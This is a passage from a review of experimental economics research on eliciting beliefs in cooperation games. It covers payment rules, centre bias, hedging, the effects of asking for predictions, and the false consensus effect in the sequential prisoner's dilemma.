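| No figures | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Verbal description only | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |

Participants who saw their winning chances on the screen misreported most of the probabilities other than one half, and their false reports were off by 17 points on average. Only 15 percent of them were truthful in all ten periods, compared with 50 percent of those who did not see the chances. Among those who saw the chances, the tilt towards one half was borderline significant (p = 0.058). The difference between the groups is much clearer, with false reports towards one half at 28.3 percent for those who saw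 the chances and 5.8 percent for those who did not.

Danz and colleagues roughly estimate that 38 percent of the first group's misreports come from the task itself, because they also occur when participants see no figures. Another 25 percent come from trouble combining the two chances, which the calculator fixed. The remaining 37 percent come from something else in the incentives, probably the appeal of insuring against the less likely urn. Several participants said they did this on purpose, and one explained that an answer of 50 percent gives a 75 percent chance of the prize whichever urn it is. Danz and colleagues also measured attitudes to risk and found that they did not predict who misreported, so the bias is not the distortion from risk attitudes that affects the quadratic rule.

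Another 60 people started without figures but learned after each period what chance of winning their reports had given them. As they learned about the incentives, the share of their reports that were false rose from 21.7 percent in the first two periods to 34.2 percent in the last two. Danz and colleagues treat this as more evidence of a pull to the centre, but in the last two periods, 8.7 percent of this group's reports on probabilities other than one half moved towards one half, while 27.5 percent moved towards the nearer extreme.

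Danz and colleagues then removed the belief question. They showed 162 people the pairs of winning chances that underlie the rule, told them the probability, 20 or 30 percent, that the first chance in the pair would count, and asked them to pick the pair they liked best. The theory assumes that people pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, but most did not. At 20 percent, half of them chose a pair closer to the centre and a fifth chose a more extreme one, so at most 30 percent chose as the theory assumes.

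The later guesses, which participants made after seeing balls from the urn, are more like beliefs about a person because participants had to work them out. When the correct answer was not close to either one half or certainty, 11.6 percent of reports were exactly one half in the group that was shown its winning chances, compared with 2.9 percent in the group that was not. The older quadratic rule did no better in a separate online test, where participants who saw its payoffs misreported 39.2 percent of the probabilities other than one half, compared with 25.6 percent for participants who did not see them.

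### Whether the result holds up

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original laboratory data with added robustness checks and confirmed the bias towards the centre. Using the same data, their report supports the original analysis but cannot show whether other participants would behave the same way.

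Healy describes contrary evidence from an unpublished study with Kagel, in which pairs of participants had to agree on a report through a chat window so the researchers could see whether anyone planned to misreport. Of the roughly 60 pairs who worked under the binarized rule, 11 discussed how different reports changed their chances and two deliberately departed from what they believed. They mostly experimented with the numbers when they did not know the answer. When participants answered alone, 97 percent correctly reported a known probability of 60 percent and 85 percent correctly reported a fair coin's. Healy and Kagel then ran a follow-up with 502 American adults online, which Healy concludes does not replicate the Pittsburgh result.

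These are lecture slides on unfinished work, and the chat study was not a hard test of centre bias, because its two easy probability questions had answers at or near one half. Healy suggests that the slider in Pittsburgh may have produced inexact answers and that the changing payoff figures may have distracted people. His participants typed a number. He and Kagel also tried the rule that pays q or 1 − q, under which anyone whose belief is above one half should claim certainty. Among the first thirty or so participants, only one suggested claiming certainty, and the partner dismissed the idea. People who ignore such a strong incentive to exaggerate may also ignore the weaker temptations to misreport under the binarized rule.

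The two teams' practical positions are similar. Healy would explain the payment in the instructions but leave it off the screen where people answer, which is nearly what the verbal-description group experienced in Pittsburgh. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this solution because, if people report truthfully only when they cannot see what a lie would earn them, the incentives are not keeping them honest.

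### Paid and unpaid answers

If payments do so little, researchers could ask people for their beliefs without paying them. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, compared unpaid answers with five paid methods in a simple two-player game. They tested whether each person's probabilities added up correctly, how well the stated beliefs predicted the other players' behaviour, and how well they predicted the person's own choices. Unpaid answers did as well as paid ones on the first two tests, but paid answers were better at predicting the person's own choices. An earlier version of the paper reported no differences among the five paid methods.

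The last test matters most to a researcher who wants to separate pessimism from unwillingness to cooperate. A pessimist can be wrong about other people and still defect because of her pessimism, so the researcher needs the belief she acted on, accurate or not. Payment may help by making people report that belief. But people who think harder about a paid question may also project their own choices onto others more, which would also tie stated beliefs more closely to choices. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

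Unpaid answers look even better when the probabilities are known. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compares them with the binarized rule and the stochastic Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, a player reports the probability q of an event, and the computer draws a random percentage. If the draw is above q, she gets a lottery that wins the prize with the drawn probability. Otherwise she wins the prize if the event happens. If she misreports, she gets the worse of the two options for some draws. Healy presents the same mechanism as a list of 100 choices between the event and a lottery, one of which counts, and points out that this spares the player from having to combine two probabilities. She only has to prefer the better option in each row.

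Both paid methods took participants more time and effort than simply asking them, and both reduced accuracy. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors, while the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism reduced accuracy by less. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from CRC TRR 190, the research centre that published the paper, errors under this mechanism were also less systematic, and participants who found it harder often put in more effort and became more accurate. Skill with probabilities reduced errors under this mechanism but not under the binarized rule. This agrees with the Pittsburgh result that people who scored well on a test of careful reasoning were no more truthful than others when they saw the winning chances without a calculator.

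### What a pull towards one half does to a study of defection

In a hypothetical sample, 100 players have identical preferences, and each cooperates if she thinks her co-player will cooperate with a probability of at least 0.8. Half believe this probability is 0.9 and cooperate, and the other half believe it is 0.1 and defect. If everyone reported honestly, the reports would explain every choice. But suppose 30 percent of each group report 0.5 to be sure of a 75 percent chance of the prize. The researcher then sees 35 players who report 0.9, 35 who report 0.1, and 30 who report 0.5, half of whom cooperated. These 30 appear to share a belief and differ in their willingness to cooperate, although they have the same preferences and different beliefs.

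The 30 percent figure is plausible. Danz and colleagues estimate that reports moved on average 29 percent of the way to the centre when the known probability was 0.2 or 0.8, and 15 percent of the way when it was 0.3 or 0.7, so confident players' reports lose the most information.

Misreported beliefs can also make unwillingness to cooperate look like uncertainty about the co-player. A player who defects even though she is sure her co-player will cooperate provides the clearest evidence of unwillingness that a one-shot game can offer. If she reports only a 0.5 chance that her co-player will cooperate, she looks merely unsure.

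Danz and colleagues repeated Niederle and Vesterlund's well-known experiment on gender and competition to show how information about the payment rule can affect a real research question. Participants added up numbers for money, then chose between a fixed rate per correct answer and a tournament that paid only the winner of a group of four. They also estimated their chance of ranking first and were paid for this estimate under the binarized rule. Only one of two treatment groups saw the chances of winning the prize that came with each possible estimate.

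| Gap between women and men | No figures (74 people) | Winning chances displayed (68 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of ranking first | −15 points | −4 points |
| Entering the tournament | −26 points | −36 points |
| Entering, after controlling for stated beliefs | −15 points | −38 points |

In the group without figures, men were more confident, and confidence accounted for a good part of the gap in entry, as in the original experiment. In the other group, the gap in confidence was too small to distinguish from zero, and controlling for beliefs left the gap in entry as large as before. A researcher with only the second group's data would conclude that women like competing less. The samples are small, but the pattern matches the one Danz and colleagues derive for beliefs pulled toward the centre. If a share α of participants report the centre whatever they believe, the measured difference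 in beliefs between two groups shrinks to 1 − α of its true size, and controlling for beliefs removes less of the gap in behaviour than it should. The corresponding mistake in a cooperation experiment is to attribute defections to unwillingness to cooperate when pessimism about others caused them.

### Which format to use for a co-player's move

Most of this evidence comes from experiments with urns, where only the payment rule gives participants a reason to misreport a probability. When the question is about a co-player's move, someone who has just defected may also want to excuse it by saying she expected him to defect. The formats differ considerably in how much this excuse would cost her in expected earnings. The table assumes an 8-dollar prize and a player who believes her co-player will cooperate with probability 0.7.

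| Format | What she claims | Lost chance of the prize | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid question | anything | none | nothing |
| Becker–DeGroot–Marschak | 0.5 | 2 points | 16 cents |
| Becker–DeGroot–Marschak | 0.3 | 8 points | 64 cents |
| Binarized rule | 0.5 | 4 points | 32 cents |
| Binarized rule | 0.3 | 16 points | $1.28 |
| Prize for naming his move correctly | "he will defect" | 40 points | $3.20 |

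The unpaid question is quick and easy to understand. It is also the natural choice with language models, which have no use for a prize. It suits experiments where participants have little need to excuse their own choices, for instance because they are predicting how others will play a game they are not playing themselves. Where participants do have something to excuse, the evidence from urn experiments on the accuracy of unpaid answers is not very reassuring.

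Paying money by the quadratic rule is defensible when the stakes are small, and experimenters don't have to explain random draws. In a study by Palfrey and Wang, included in Healy's survey, the quadratic and logarithmic rules, both incentive-compatible, produced better forecasts of play in games than the rule that pays q or 1 − q. But reports under the quadratic rule are still hard to interpret when cautious people hold strong beliefs, so it is a poor choice for finding confident pessimists.

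The binarized rule has stronger theoretical support, and a large lie reduces expected winnings more under it than under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. It seems to work best when participants know that honesty pays but do not see a table of winning chances beside the question. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism is easier to reason about because participants can consider one row at a time, and it seems better suited to those who are comfortable with numbers and have time to read the instructions. A larger prize would increase the expected loss from lying under either method, but it would also make hedging between the prediction and the game more tempting. Gächter and Renner found that paying for predictions can change how people play.

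Danz and colleagues lean towards coarser questions. If the researcher asks whether the co-player will cooperate or defect, and pays only for a correct answer, anyone with a firm view gives up a lot of expected pay by answering falsely. The answer shows only whether a belief is above or below 50 percent, though. A player who cooperates only if she thinks cooperation at least 80 percent likely may put it at 60 percent, defect, and still truthfully predict cooperation. The researcher would then wrongly count her as unwilling to cooperate. Danz and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the belief exceeds the cutoff at which the theory predicts a different choice, which for this player is 80 percent. But the cutoff differs between players and depends on their preferences, so the researcher has to measure those first.

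## How asking and paying for predictions changes the choices

A payment rule that rewards honesty perfectly in an urn experiment can still fail in a cooperation game, because the person making the prediction also plays the game. Asking for her prediction may make her think about the game differently and choose another move, which is called contamination. Paying for the prediction gives her two sources of income that depend on the same co-player, so she can use one to insure against a loss on the other. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) point out in *Belief elicitation in experiments* that, in theory, a player's beliefs affect her earnings only through her move, but a paid prediction is itself a second move.

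Researchers who don't worry that asking for predictions changes choices usually assume that players form expectations anyway, and that asking only reveals them. Blanco and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study by Bhatt and Camerer that casts doubt on this. Choosing a move and forming a belief involved substantially different processes, and the active brain areas overlapped in the 23 percent of trials where players had accurate beliefs and best-responded to them. Some players may therefore have no definite expectation until asked.

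### The same game with and without predictions

In *The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments*, Gächter and Renner (2010) tested whether asking or paying for predictions changes contributions in a public goods game with a limited number of rounds. Some groups only chose contributions. Others also predicted what the other members would contribute, and some of these groups were paid for accurate predictions.

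Payment made predictions significantly more accurate. Trautmann and van de Kuilen found no gain in accuracy in their simple two-player game, but players in a repeated game can study earlier rounds, so extra effort can improve their predictions. Some of the improvement may also come from steadier contributions, which are easier to predict.

Groups that were paid for their predictions also tended to contribute more than groups that made unpaid predictions or none. Asking for predictions without paying for them did not raise contributions. Gächter and Renner call the gain in accuracy significant but describe the rise in contributions only as a tendency.

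Contributions also rose slightly more steeply with stated beliefs when predictions were paid. Better measurement alone could explain this. If unpaid answers contain random errors with a quarter of the variance of the true beliefs, the estimated regression slope is only 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the true slope, and players look less responsive to others than they are. But payment may also make players think more about the others when they choose, and so match them more closely, which would change the conditional cooperation the experiment was meant to measure.

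The Zurich experiment paid participants for predictions in its ten rounds, but not in the contribution tables. They gave more in the ten rounds than their tables implied, and Gächter and Renner's result suggests that paying for predictions might explain part of the excess. Nobody can check this with the Zurich data, because every participant made predictions.

It is also hard to say why paid groups gave more. They may have become more optimistic about the others, or more willing to give at the same level of optimism. The natural comparison is with groups that made no predictions, but nobody knows what those groups expected. A researcher cannot ask people for their beliefs and also observe what they would have done unasked.

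### Lower contributions, or no change

Rachel Croson reported the opposite effect in 2000. In her public goods game, players who stated their beliefs contributed less than players who did not. In her prisoner's dilemma, asking players about their partner, without paying for the answers, made them more likely to defect, which is the dominant strategy because it earns more whatever the partner does.

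In *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, a comment on Croson's paper from the same year, Wilcox and Feltovich report a similar public goods experiment in which they found no such drop. They considered the small differences between the two experiments but thought none gave a completely satisfying explanation. They conclude that it may be difficult to predict when belief questions will have unwanted effects.

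| Experiment | Game | Predictions | Effect on play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gächter and Renner | repeated public goods | unpaid | no rise in contributions |
| Gächter and Renner | repeated public goods | paid | higher contributions |
| Croson | public goods | paid | lower contributions |
| Croson | prisoner's dilemma | unpaid | more defection |
| Wilcox and Feltovich | public goods, similar to Croson's | paid | no drop in contributions |
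| Erev, Bornstein and Wallsten | public goods | unpaid | less response to payoff differences |

*Belief Elicitation in Experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2008), an earlier version of the 2010 paper, lists three more studies that found no significant change in behaviour. It also cites Rutström and Wilcox, who found an effect only for players whose strategies had very unequal payoffs.

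One proposed explanation is that asking for a prediction draws a player's attention to her own incentives. A player who has to predict her partner's choice is likely to consider both cases and notice that defecting earns her more in each. If she would have cooperated on a hunch, she might then change her mind. This fits Croson's results well but Gächter and Renner's badly, because their unpaid groups made predictions too and did not give less, and their paid groups, who presumably thought harder, gave more. Both results could be right if thinking about others has different effects in different games. In a repeated game, it may also remind a player that a generous contribution can encourage the others. But this would not explain Wilcox and Feltovich's results, because their game closely resembled Croson's.

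The size of the prize may matter too. Experimenters usually compare it with what a player can earn in the game, but the cost of cooperating is often the better comparison. The Zurich prize of 21 centimes for an exact prediction was small compared with a player's earnings, but contributing a token cost her only 4.2 centimes, so the prize equalled the cost of contributing five. A prize of that size also gives members of a fixed group a reason to want predictable behaviour, and everybody giving 20 tokens is both easy to predict and profitable. This might raise contributions without making anyone more generous, although it can't explain why contributions would fall.

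In repeated games, timing seems the weakest of the three explanations. Asking for a prediction before a move can influence it, but asking afterwards can't unless the player expected the question. This difference matters in a one-shot dilemma, and it also arises when researchers have language models predict before they move. But in a ten-round game, a question asked after any move except the last can still influence the next one.

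None of these explanations covers all the results, so an experimenter can't know in advance whether asking for predictions will raise or lower cooperation. She can find out by adding a control group that makes no predictions, but this requires more participants and detects only a change in the average. If asking turns ten of 100 players from cooperators into defectors and another ten from defectors into cooperators, the cooperation rate will be the same as in the control group, even though asking changed the choices of a fifth of the players. The studies that found no change in average behaviour can't rule this out.

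### How hedging imitates pessimism

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more if the partner cooperates, whatever the player does. With the usual payoffs, a defector gets 5 dollars if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner defects, while a cooperator gets 3 or 0. A risk-averse player therefore gains from a prediction that pays most when the partner defects, because it offsets the lower earnings from the game.

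The simplest case is a yes-or-no question with a prize of 4 dollars for the right answer. A player who has defected and guesses that her partner will cooperate earns 9 dollars if he does and 1 dollar if he doesn't. If she guesses that he will defect, she gets 5 dollars either way. Suppose again that her utility is the square root of her total earnings. The safe 5 dollars gives her a utility of 2.24, and guessing that he will cooperate gives her an expected utility of 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, where p is her belief that he will cooperate. She therefore says "he will defect" at any belief up to about 0.62. At a belief of 0.6, she thinks cooperation is more likely than not, but the researcher records her as a pessimist.

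Finer questions have the same problem, even under the binarized scoring rule. Its protection against risk aversion depends on a player having only two possible earnings, and payment for the game doubles that number. With a prize of 8 dollars, a defector can finish with 5 or 13 dollars if her partner cooperates, and with 1 or 9 if he defects. For the square-root player, the prize adds 1.37 to her utility when the partner cooperates (√13 − √5) and 2 when he defects (√9 − √1). She values it more when the game has left her poorer, so she shifts her chances of winning towards that case. Her best report q satisfies

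q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × [value of the prize if he cooperates / value of the prize if he defects].

At a belief of 0.7 the right-hand side is 2.33 × 0.68, or 1.60, and she reports 0.62.

| True belief | Report if only the prediction pays | Report after defecting | Report after cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The errors from hedging are all towards pessimism, unlike the pull towards one half in the Pittsburgh experiments, which raises the reports of people who expect defection and lowers those of people who expect cooperation.

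Suppose a selfish defector believes that her partner will cooperate with probability 0.82. The inequity-averse player from the first section cooperates whenever her belief is above 0.8, so an honest report would show that the defector is not that kind of player. But with these payments the defector reports 0.76, a belief at which the inequity-averse player would also defect. The researcher can then no longer rule out that the defector was willing to cooperate but too pessimistic about her partner.

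Cooperators shade their reports downward even more, because they get nothing from the game if their partner defects. Those with a belief of 0.5 report 0.36, and may look like altruists who cooperate even though they expect to lose by it.

Hedging can also change what players do. Blanco and colleagues describe an investor in a trust game who is only moderately optimistic and would normally keep her money. If a pessimistic prediction could earn her money when the investment fails, she may invest. To the researcher, she then appears to trust someone she expects to exploit her, when she is more hopeful than she reports and less willing to take risks than her investment suggests.

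The gain from this is small. For the defector with a belief of 0.7, reporting 0.62 instead is worth about as much as 7 extra cents for certain. Experiments would need to test whether real participants notice the gain and bother to act on it.

### Looking for hedging in the laboratory

Blanco and colleagues tested for hedging by comparing two groups that differed only in how they were paid. One group received the sum of their earnings from the game and the prediction, which is the usual practice. The other was paid for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random at the end, so earnings in one could not make up for a loss in the other. This group's exchange rate was twice as high, so each task was worth as much on average as in the first group.

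Their first test used a sequential prisoner's dilemma with 60 students at Royal Holloway, in sessions of ten. If the first mover defected, the game ended and each player got 10 units. If she cooperated, the second mover could either cooperate, giving each player 14, or defect, taking 17 and leaving her with 7. All the students first decided whether they would cooperate as second movers if the first mover cooperated. Next they guessed how many of the nine others had chosen to cooperate in that role, earning up to 15 units under a quadratic scoring rule. Finally, they decided whether to cooperate as first movers, and the computer then assigned the roles.

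A risk-neutral, selfish first mover should cooperate if she thinks the chance of a cooperative second mover is at least 3/7, or about 43 percent. If people hedged, the students who were paid for both tasks should have cooperated more often as first movers, or the cooperators among them should have predicted less cooperation from second movers.

| First-mover behaviour | Both tasks paid | One task paid at random |
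|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 16 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Average guess among cooperators | 6.13 of 9 | 6.18 of 9 |
| Average guess among defectors | 2.64 of 9 | 2.69 of 9 |
| Move was the selfish, risk-neutral best response to the guess | 27 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The groups were almost identical, with no statistically significant differences. Hedging should show most clearly when someone cooperates after a guess so low that defecting would have been the better bet, but nobody who was paid for both tasks did this. In a questionnaire afterwards, half of the students said they had considered the tasks jointly, but none described using a guess to offset the risk of a move. Several said they had stated a less extreme belief because it was safer, which is the ordinary effect of risk aversion under a quadratic scoring rule.

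With groups this small, cooperators' average guesses have a margin of error of about 1.1 players in either direction. Hedging that lowered their guesses by one player in nine, or 11 percentage points, could have gone undetected. That is close to the 13 points by which the cooperator in the table above understates a belief of 0.7. The experiment rules out large and widespread hedging in this game, but not modest hedging.

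Blanco and colleagues' 2008 version added an individual decision that should have made insurance more natural. Each of 38 participants chose between a safe 10 units and an investment in one fictitious stock, which paid 14 if it did well and 7 if it did badly. The stock came from a basket of nine, each with a 51 percent chance of doing well, and participants then guessed how many of the nine would do well. Five was the best guess, but an investor who guessed four gave up only about 0.03 units on average, less than 2 pence, and made her total earnings a little steadier. Only two of the 25 investors guessed four, while four guessed six, which provides no insurance. Four of the 13 people who did not invest also guessed four, though they had nothing to insure. The guesses other than five look like ordinary mistakes, and Blanco and colleagues concluded at the time that hedging was not a serious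 concern.

They qualified this in 2010, after a second set of experiments in Copenhagen. Pairs of students played a coordination game in which each chose A or B and earned a fixed sum if the choices matched. Each could also earn the same sum by correctly guessing the partner's choice. A student who chooses A and guesses B always earns exactly one of the two prizes. If she chooses A and guesses A, she earns both or neither. A student with square-root utility prefers the safe combination unless she thinks her partner is more than about 71 percent likely to choose A.

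Players did hedge here, and a sizable share stated beliefs that contradicted their own moves. Many of those paid for both tasks later explained the logic of hedging in their own words. Some had seen the opportunity but passed it up because they preferred the riskier option with higher average pay. Others expected their partners to hedge, which made them surer of what their partners would do, and they best-responded to that. Because paying for predictions also changed the beliefs and moves of people who did not hedge, the average amount of hedging understates the effect of paying.

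Blanco and colleagues conclude that hedging is a problem when the opportunity is obvious and the incentives are strong. Most cooperation experiments that ask for a probability or an average resemble the prisoner's dilemma in that study more than its coordination game. The exception is the yes-or-no prediction with a prize for the right answer, which Danz and colleagues lean towards. It leaves less room for the pull towards one half, but the chance to hedge is about as easy to spot as in Copenhagen. A cooperator who can win 3 dollars for a correct guess can be sure of 3 dollars by predicting that the other player will defect.

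### What each remedy assumes and costs

Experimenters can limit hedging in several ways. The table shows some of them applied to the defector with square-root utility who believes there is a 0.7 probability that her partner will cooperate, still under the binarized rule.

| Arrangement | Her best report |
|---|---|
| Game and prediction both paid, 8-dollar prize | 0.62 |
| The same, with the prediction after the move | 0.62 |
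| The same, with a 1-dollar prize | 0.55 |
| Prediction about a different player, 8-dollar prize | 0.68 |
| One of the two tasks paid at random | 0.70 |

**Paying one task at random** is the only arrangement in the table that restores the honest report. If the draw picks the prediction, she has no game earnings to insure, and if it picks the game, her report does not affect her pay. This assumes that the answer a player prefers when a task stands alone is still the one she prefers when the task is part of a lottery over tasks. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) call this condition monotonicity and show that, if it holds, paying for one randomly chosen decision is incentive-compatible.

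People who dislike unknown odds can hedge even when only one task, picked at random, is paid. Suppose a player in the coordination game thinks the chance that her partner picks A could be anything from 40 to 80 percent, and judges every option by its worst case. If only the guess paid, she would guess A, since its worst case is 40 percent and B's is 20 percent. But if she has chosen A and a coin decides which task pays, she guesses B, because that gives her a 50 percent chance of a prize whatever her partner does, while guessing A might leave her with only 40 percent. A few of the Copenhagen students gave this kind of reason for hedging-like answers under random payment, which Blanco and colleagues call "pseudo-hedging".

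The same attitude matters in the prisoner's dilemma. A defector with the same range of beliefs and no aversion to known risks would report 0.5 if only the prediction paid. If a coin flip decided whether she was paid for the prediction or the game, she would report 0.4, because her worst case would then be a partner who is likely to defect. Random payment therefore removes hedging against known risks, but a player who is averse to unknown risks can still look more pessimistic than she would if only the prediction paid.

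When only the choice or the prediction is paid, selected at random, each task counts half the time. The experimenter must therefore double the stakes to keep the same average incentive, as Blanco and colleagues did, or accept weaker incentives. Random payment also doesn't prevent participants from choosing differently because they thought about the prediction question.

**Small prizes** are the most common precaution, and the Zurich experiment relied on them. They work if people don't bother with small gains. In the example, cutting the prize from 8 dollars to 1 reduces the value of hedging from 7 cents to about 3. But a player who does bother will shade her report more, to 0.55 instead of 0.62. A large prize partly makes up for a partner's defection, so its value to her differs less between the two cases, whereas a small prize leaves her almost as poor as before when her partner defects.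 A small prize also limits how far insurance can tempt her into a riskier move, so it protects the choice better than the prediction. However, small prizes give players less reason to predict carefully. Gächter and Renner's unpaid predictions were less accurate than the paid ones, and a prize small enough to ignore may work little better than no prize.

Asking a player to predict the move of someone other than her partner breaks the direct link between her payment from the game and her payment for the prediction. Armantier and Treich used this method in an auction experiment, where participants bid against one person and made predictions about another. The method assumes that one stranger's behaviour is unrelated to another's, but a player who is unsure how cooperative the group is cannot assume this. Suppose she thinks that either 90 percent or 50 percent of the group cooperate, with equal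 probability. If her partner defects, the less cooperative group becomes more likely, so a low prediction about a third person still weakly insures her against defection, and she reports 0.68 instead of her actual expectation of 0.70. The method suits one-shot games between strangers. In a repeated game with a fixed partner, a prediction about someone else no longer measures the belief behind the player's move.

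A stricter version asks for predictions from people with no stake in the game. Blanco and colleagues cite an experiment by Offerman, Sonnemans and Schram in which spectators only stated beliefs. Their predictions did not differ significantly from those of players who were paid for both playing and predicting. Haruvy and colleagues found that observers of asset markets predicted values no more accurately than traders did. Both results suggest that having a stake in the outcome did little to distort predictions. But a spectator's belief cannot explain why a particular player defected, so a study of pessimism needs both the prediction and the move from the same person.

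**Asking after the choice** keeps the question from influencing the choice, provided the player doesn't expect it. The surprise works only once per participant, so it is of little use in repeated games. Players can still hedge, because someone who has already defected can use her prediction to insure her earnings. Blanco and colleagues even put the investment before the guess in their stock experiment to make the chance to hedge *more* obvious. Players may also invent a belief to justify the choice they just made. Asking before the choice avoids that but risks influencing the choice, as Croson found.

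Leaving predictions unpaid removes the motive for hedging, and in Gächter and Renner's experiment unpaid questions did not raise contributions. But this approach relies on people taking the question seriously without a reward, and the unpaid predictions there were less accurate. In a repeated public goods game, where paid predictions seem to alter play, the loss of accuracy may be acceptable. In a one-shot dilemma, random payment with an unannounced question after the move is the better choice, since there are no later rounds for the question to disturb. A control group that makes no predictions is still useful for checking whether participants guessed that the question was coming.

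## The sequential prisoner's dilemma and the projection of one's own choice onto others

Even when a player predicts honestly, without hedging or being influenced by the payment rule, her prediction may depend on what she has chosen or is inclined to do. Players who cooperate in social dilemmas expect more cooperation from others than defectors do. Kelley and Stahelski described this pattern in 1970, and Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977) also found it in *Behavior, communication, and assumptions about other people's behavior in a commons dilemma*.

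The usual explanation for why cooperators expect more cooperation is that beliefs drive choices. Hashidate takes this view furthest, arguing that players' beliefs about each other's altruism sustain cooperation, rather than altruism itself. But projection, which psychologists call the false consensus effect, would produce the same pattern, and so would stating beliefs to justify a choice already made. A 1985 meta-analysis already covered 115 tests of the false consensus effect. Kelley and Stahelski suggested that experience also plays a part, because competitive people provoke cooperative partners into competing and so meet more competition than other people do.

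All of these would make predictions and choices agree. But if a defector expected her partner to defect because she was inclined to defect herself, learning that her partner had cooperated would correct her belief without changing her choice.

### One's own choice as evidence

Projection sounds like a mistake, but it can be good reasoning. Suppose a player knows nothing about the people in the room and considers every share of cooperators θ, from 0 to 1, equally likely. She then notices that she wants to cooperate herself. She is one person from this population, and a cooperative person is more likely to turn up in a cooperative population, so by Bayes' rule she should weight each possible share by θ. Her belief now has the density 2θ, and her estimate of the share is

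∫₀¹ θ × 2θ dθ = 2/3.

A player who wants to defect weights each possible share of cooperators, θ, by 1 − θ and estimates that 1/3 of players cooperate. This player and one who wants to cooperate started with the same information and reasoned correctly, yet their estimates differ by 33 percentage points.

The gap between cooperators' and defectors' estimates should shrink as they learn about other people. A player who has seen n others, k of whom cooperated, estimates the cooperation rate as (k + 2)/(n + 3) if she cooperates herself and (k + 1)/(n + 3) if she defects, so the difference is 1/(n + 3). After nine observations it is about 8 percentage points. The consensus effect is therefore "false" only if people give their own choice more weight than they would give a stranger's. Engelmann and Strobel reported in 2000 that their participants showed a clear consensus effect but did not overweight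 their own choices, at least when they had representative information and were paid for accuracy.

The calculation assumes that a player resembles the others as much as they resemble one another. This is reasonable for students in one laboratory. A language model that knows its partner is a copy of itself has much better reason than the students do to project its own choice onto its partner.

### The same person in both roles

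The 60 students whom Blanco and colleagues tested for hedging were part of a larger experiment with 160 participants. In *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2009) used the full experiment to find out why people who cooperate as first movers in a sequential prisoner's dilemma also tend to cooperate as second movers. Both players got 10 if the first mover defected and 14 if both cooperated. If the first mover cooperated and the second defected, the first got 7 and the second got 17. Every student decided in both roles, first as second mover and then as first mover.

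The second move, like an entry in the Zurich contribution table, measures preferences independently of beliefs. The first move also depends on how many second movers the student expects to repay cooperation.

The standard models of fairness do not explain why the same people should cooperate in both roles. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a second mover repays cooperation if her dislike of being ahead, β, is above 0.3. A first mover with a dislike of being behind, α, cooperates only if she believes the second mover will repay her with a probability of at least

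(3 + 10α)/(7 + 10α).

This is 43 percent for a selfish player and 69 percent for someone with an α of 0.6. If people who mind being ahead also mind being behind, then, given the same beliefs, those who repay cooperation should be less willing to offer it.

Projection would reverse the prediction. A student who would repay cooperation infers that about 67 percent of the others would too. That is above the 43 percent needed, so offering cooperation is worth it for the money alone. A student who would exploit a cooperator infers that only 33 percent would repay, and keeps her 10. Their first moves would match their second moves, although neither student values cooperating first for its own sake.

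Blanco and colleagues compared three groups. The baseline group made both choices without predicting second moves. Between their two choices, the students from the hedging test guessed how many of the nine others in their session had cooperated as second movers. A third group learned the true number before choosing a first move.

| | Baseline (40 people) | Predicted second moves (60) | Learned the true number (60) |
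|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated as second mover | 55% | 53% | 55% |
| Cooperated as first mover | 28% | 55% | 57% |
| First-mover cooperation among those who cooperated as second mover | 45% | 84% | 70% |
| First-mover cooperation among those who defected as second mover | 6% | 21% | 41% |

In the baseline group, 12 of the 29 students who defected as first movers would have cooperated as second movers if the first mover had cooperated. They defected out of fear of exploitation or low expectations of others, and an observer who saw only the first moves could not have told them from the other 17.

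Asking for predictions doubled first-mover cooperation. Croson's questions reduced cooperation, but defection was the dominant strategy in her game, whereas here enough second movers cooperated that first movers earned more by cooperating. In both experiments, being asked may have moved people towards the choice that earned them more. Asking also raised the correlation between choices in the two roles from 0.39 in the baseline group to 0.60, so beliefs and choices are probably more closely linked in the group that made predictions than when nobody asks.

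The students' guesses fit the projection account well. The rank correlation between a student's guess and her own second move was 0.81, and between her guess and her first move 0.86. The 17 students who expected three or fewer cooperators all defected as first movers, and the 13 who expected seven or more all cooperated. Ten students defected although cooperating would have earned more on average given their guess, but for six of them, who had guessed four, the difference was only about 1 percent.

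First movers who cooperated guessed 6.2 out of nine on average, and those who defected guessed 2.7. These averages are close to the 6 and 3 that a uniform prior implies for people with cooperative and uncooperative inclinations. But individual guesses ranged from 0 to 9, and only seven of the 60 were exactly right. The students must have started with different expectations, or some were projecting much more strongly than one observation justifies.

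### When players knew the true number

In the group that made predictions, Blanco and colleagues found no detectable relationship between a student's second move and her first move once they controlled for her guess. They warn against concluding that beliefs explain the whole link between the two moves, because the second move is a crude measure of preference with only two possible values. A student who feels strongly about cooperation probably also makes a higher guess than one who only just decided to repay, so her guess partly reflects the strength of her preference. Some of the effect of preference is then attributed to belief in a regression.

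Telling students how many of the nine others had actually cooperated solves the problem because that number does not depend on their own preferences. Students who had cooperated as second movers still cooperated more often as first movers. The paper's regression coefficients imply that, when four of the nine others had cooperated, the chance of a cooperative first move was 57 percent for a student who had cooperated as a second mover and 31 percent for one who had defected. Across the numbers students saw, from two to eight, the implied gap is between 11 and 26 points. The text of the paper gives three to seven points, which cannot be derived from the printed coefficients.

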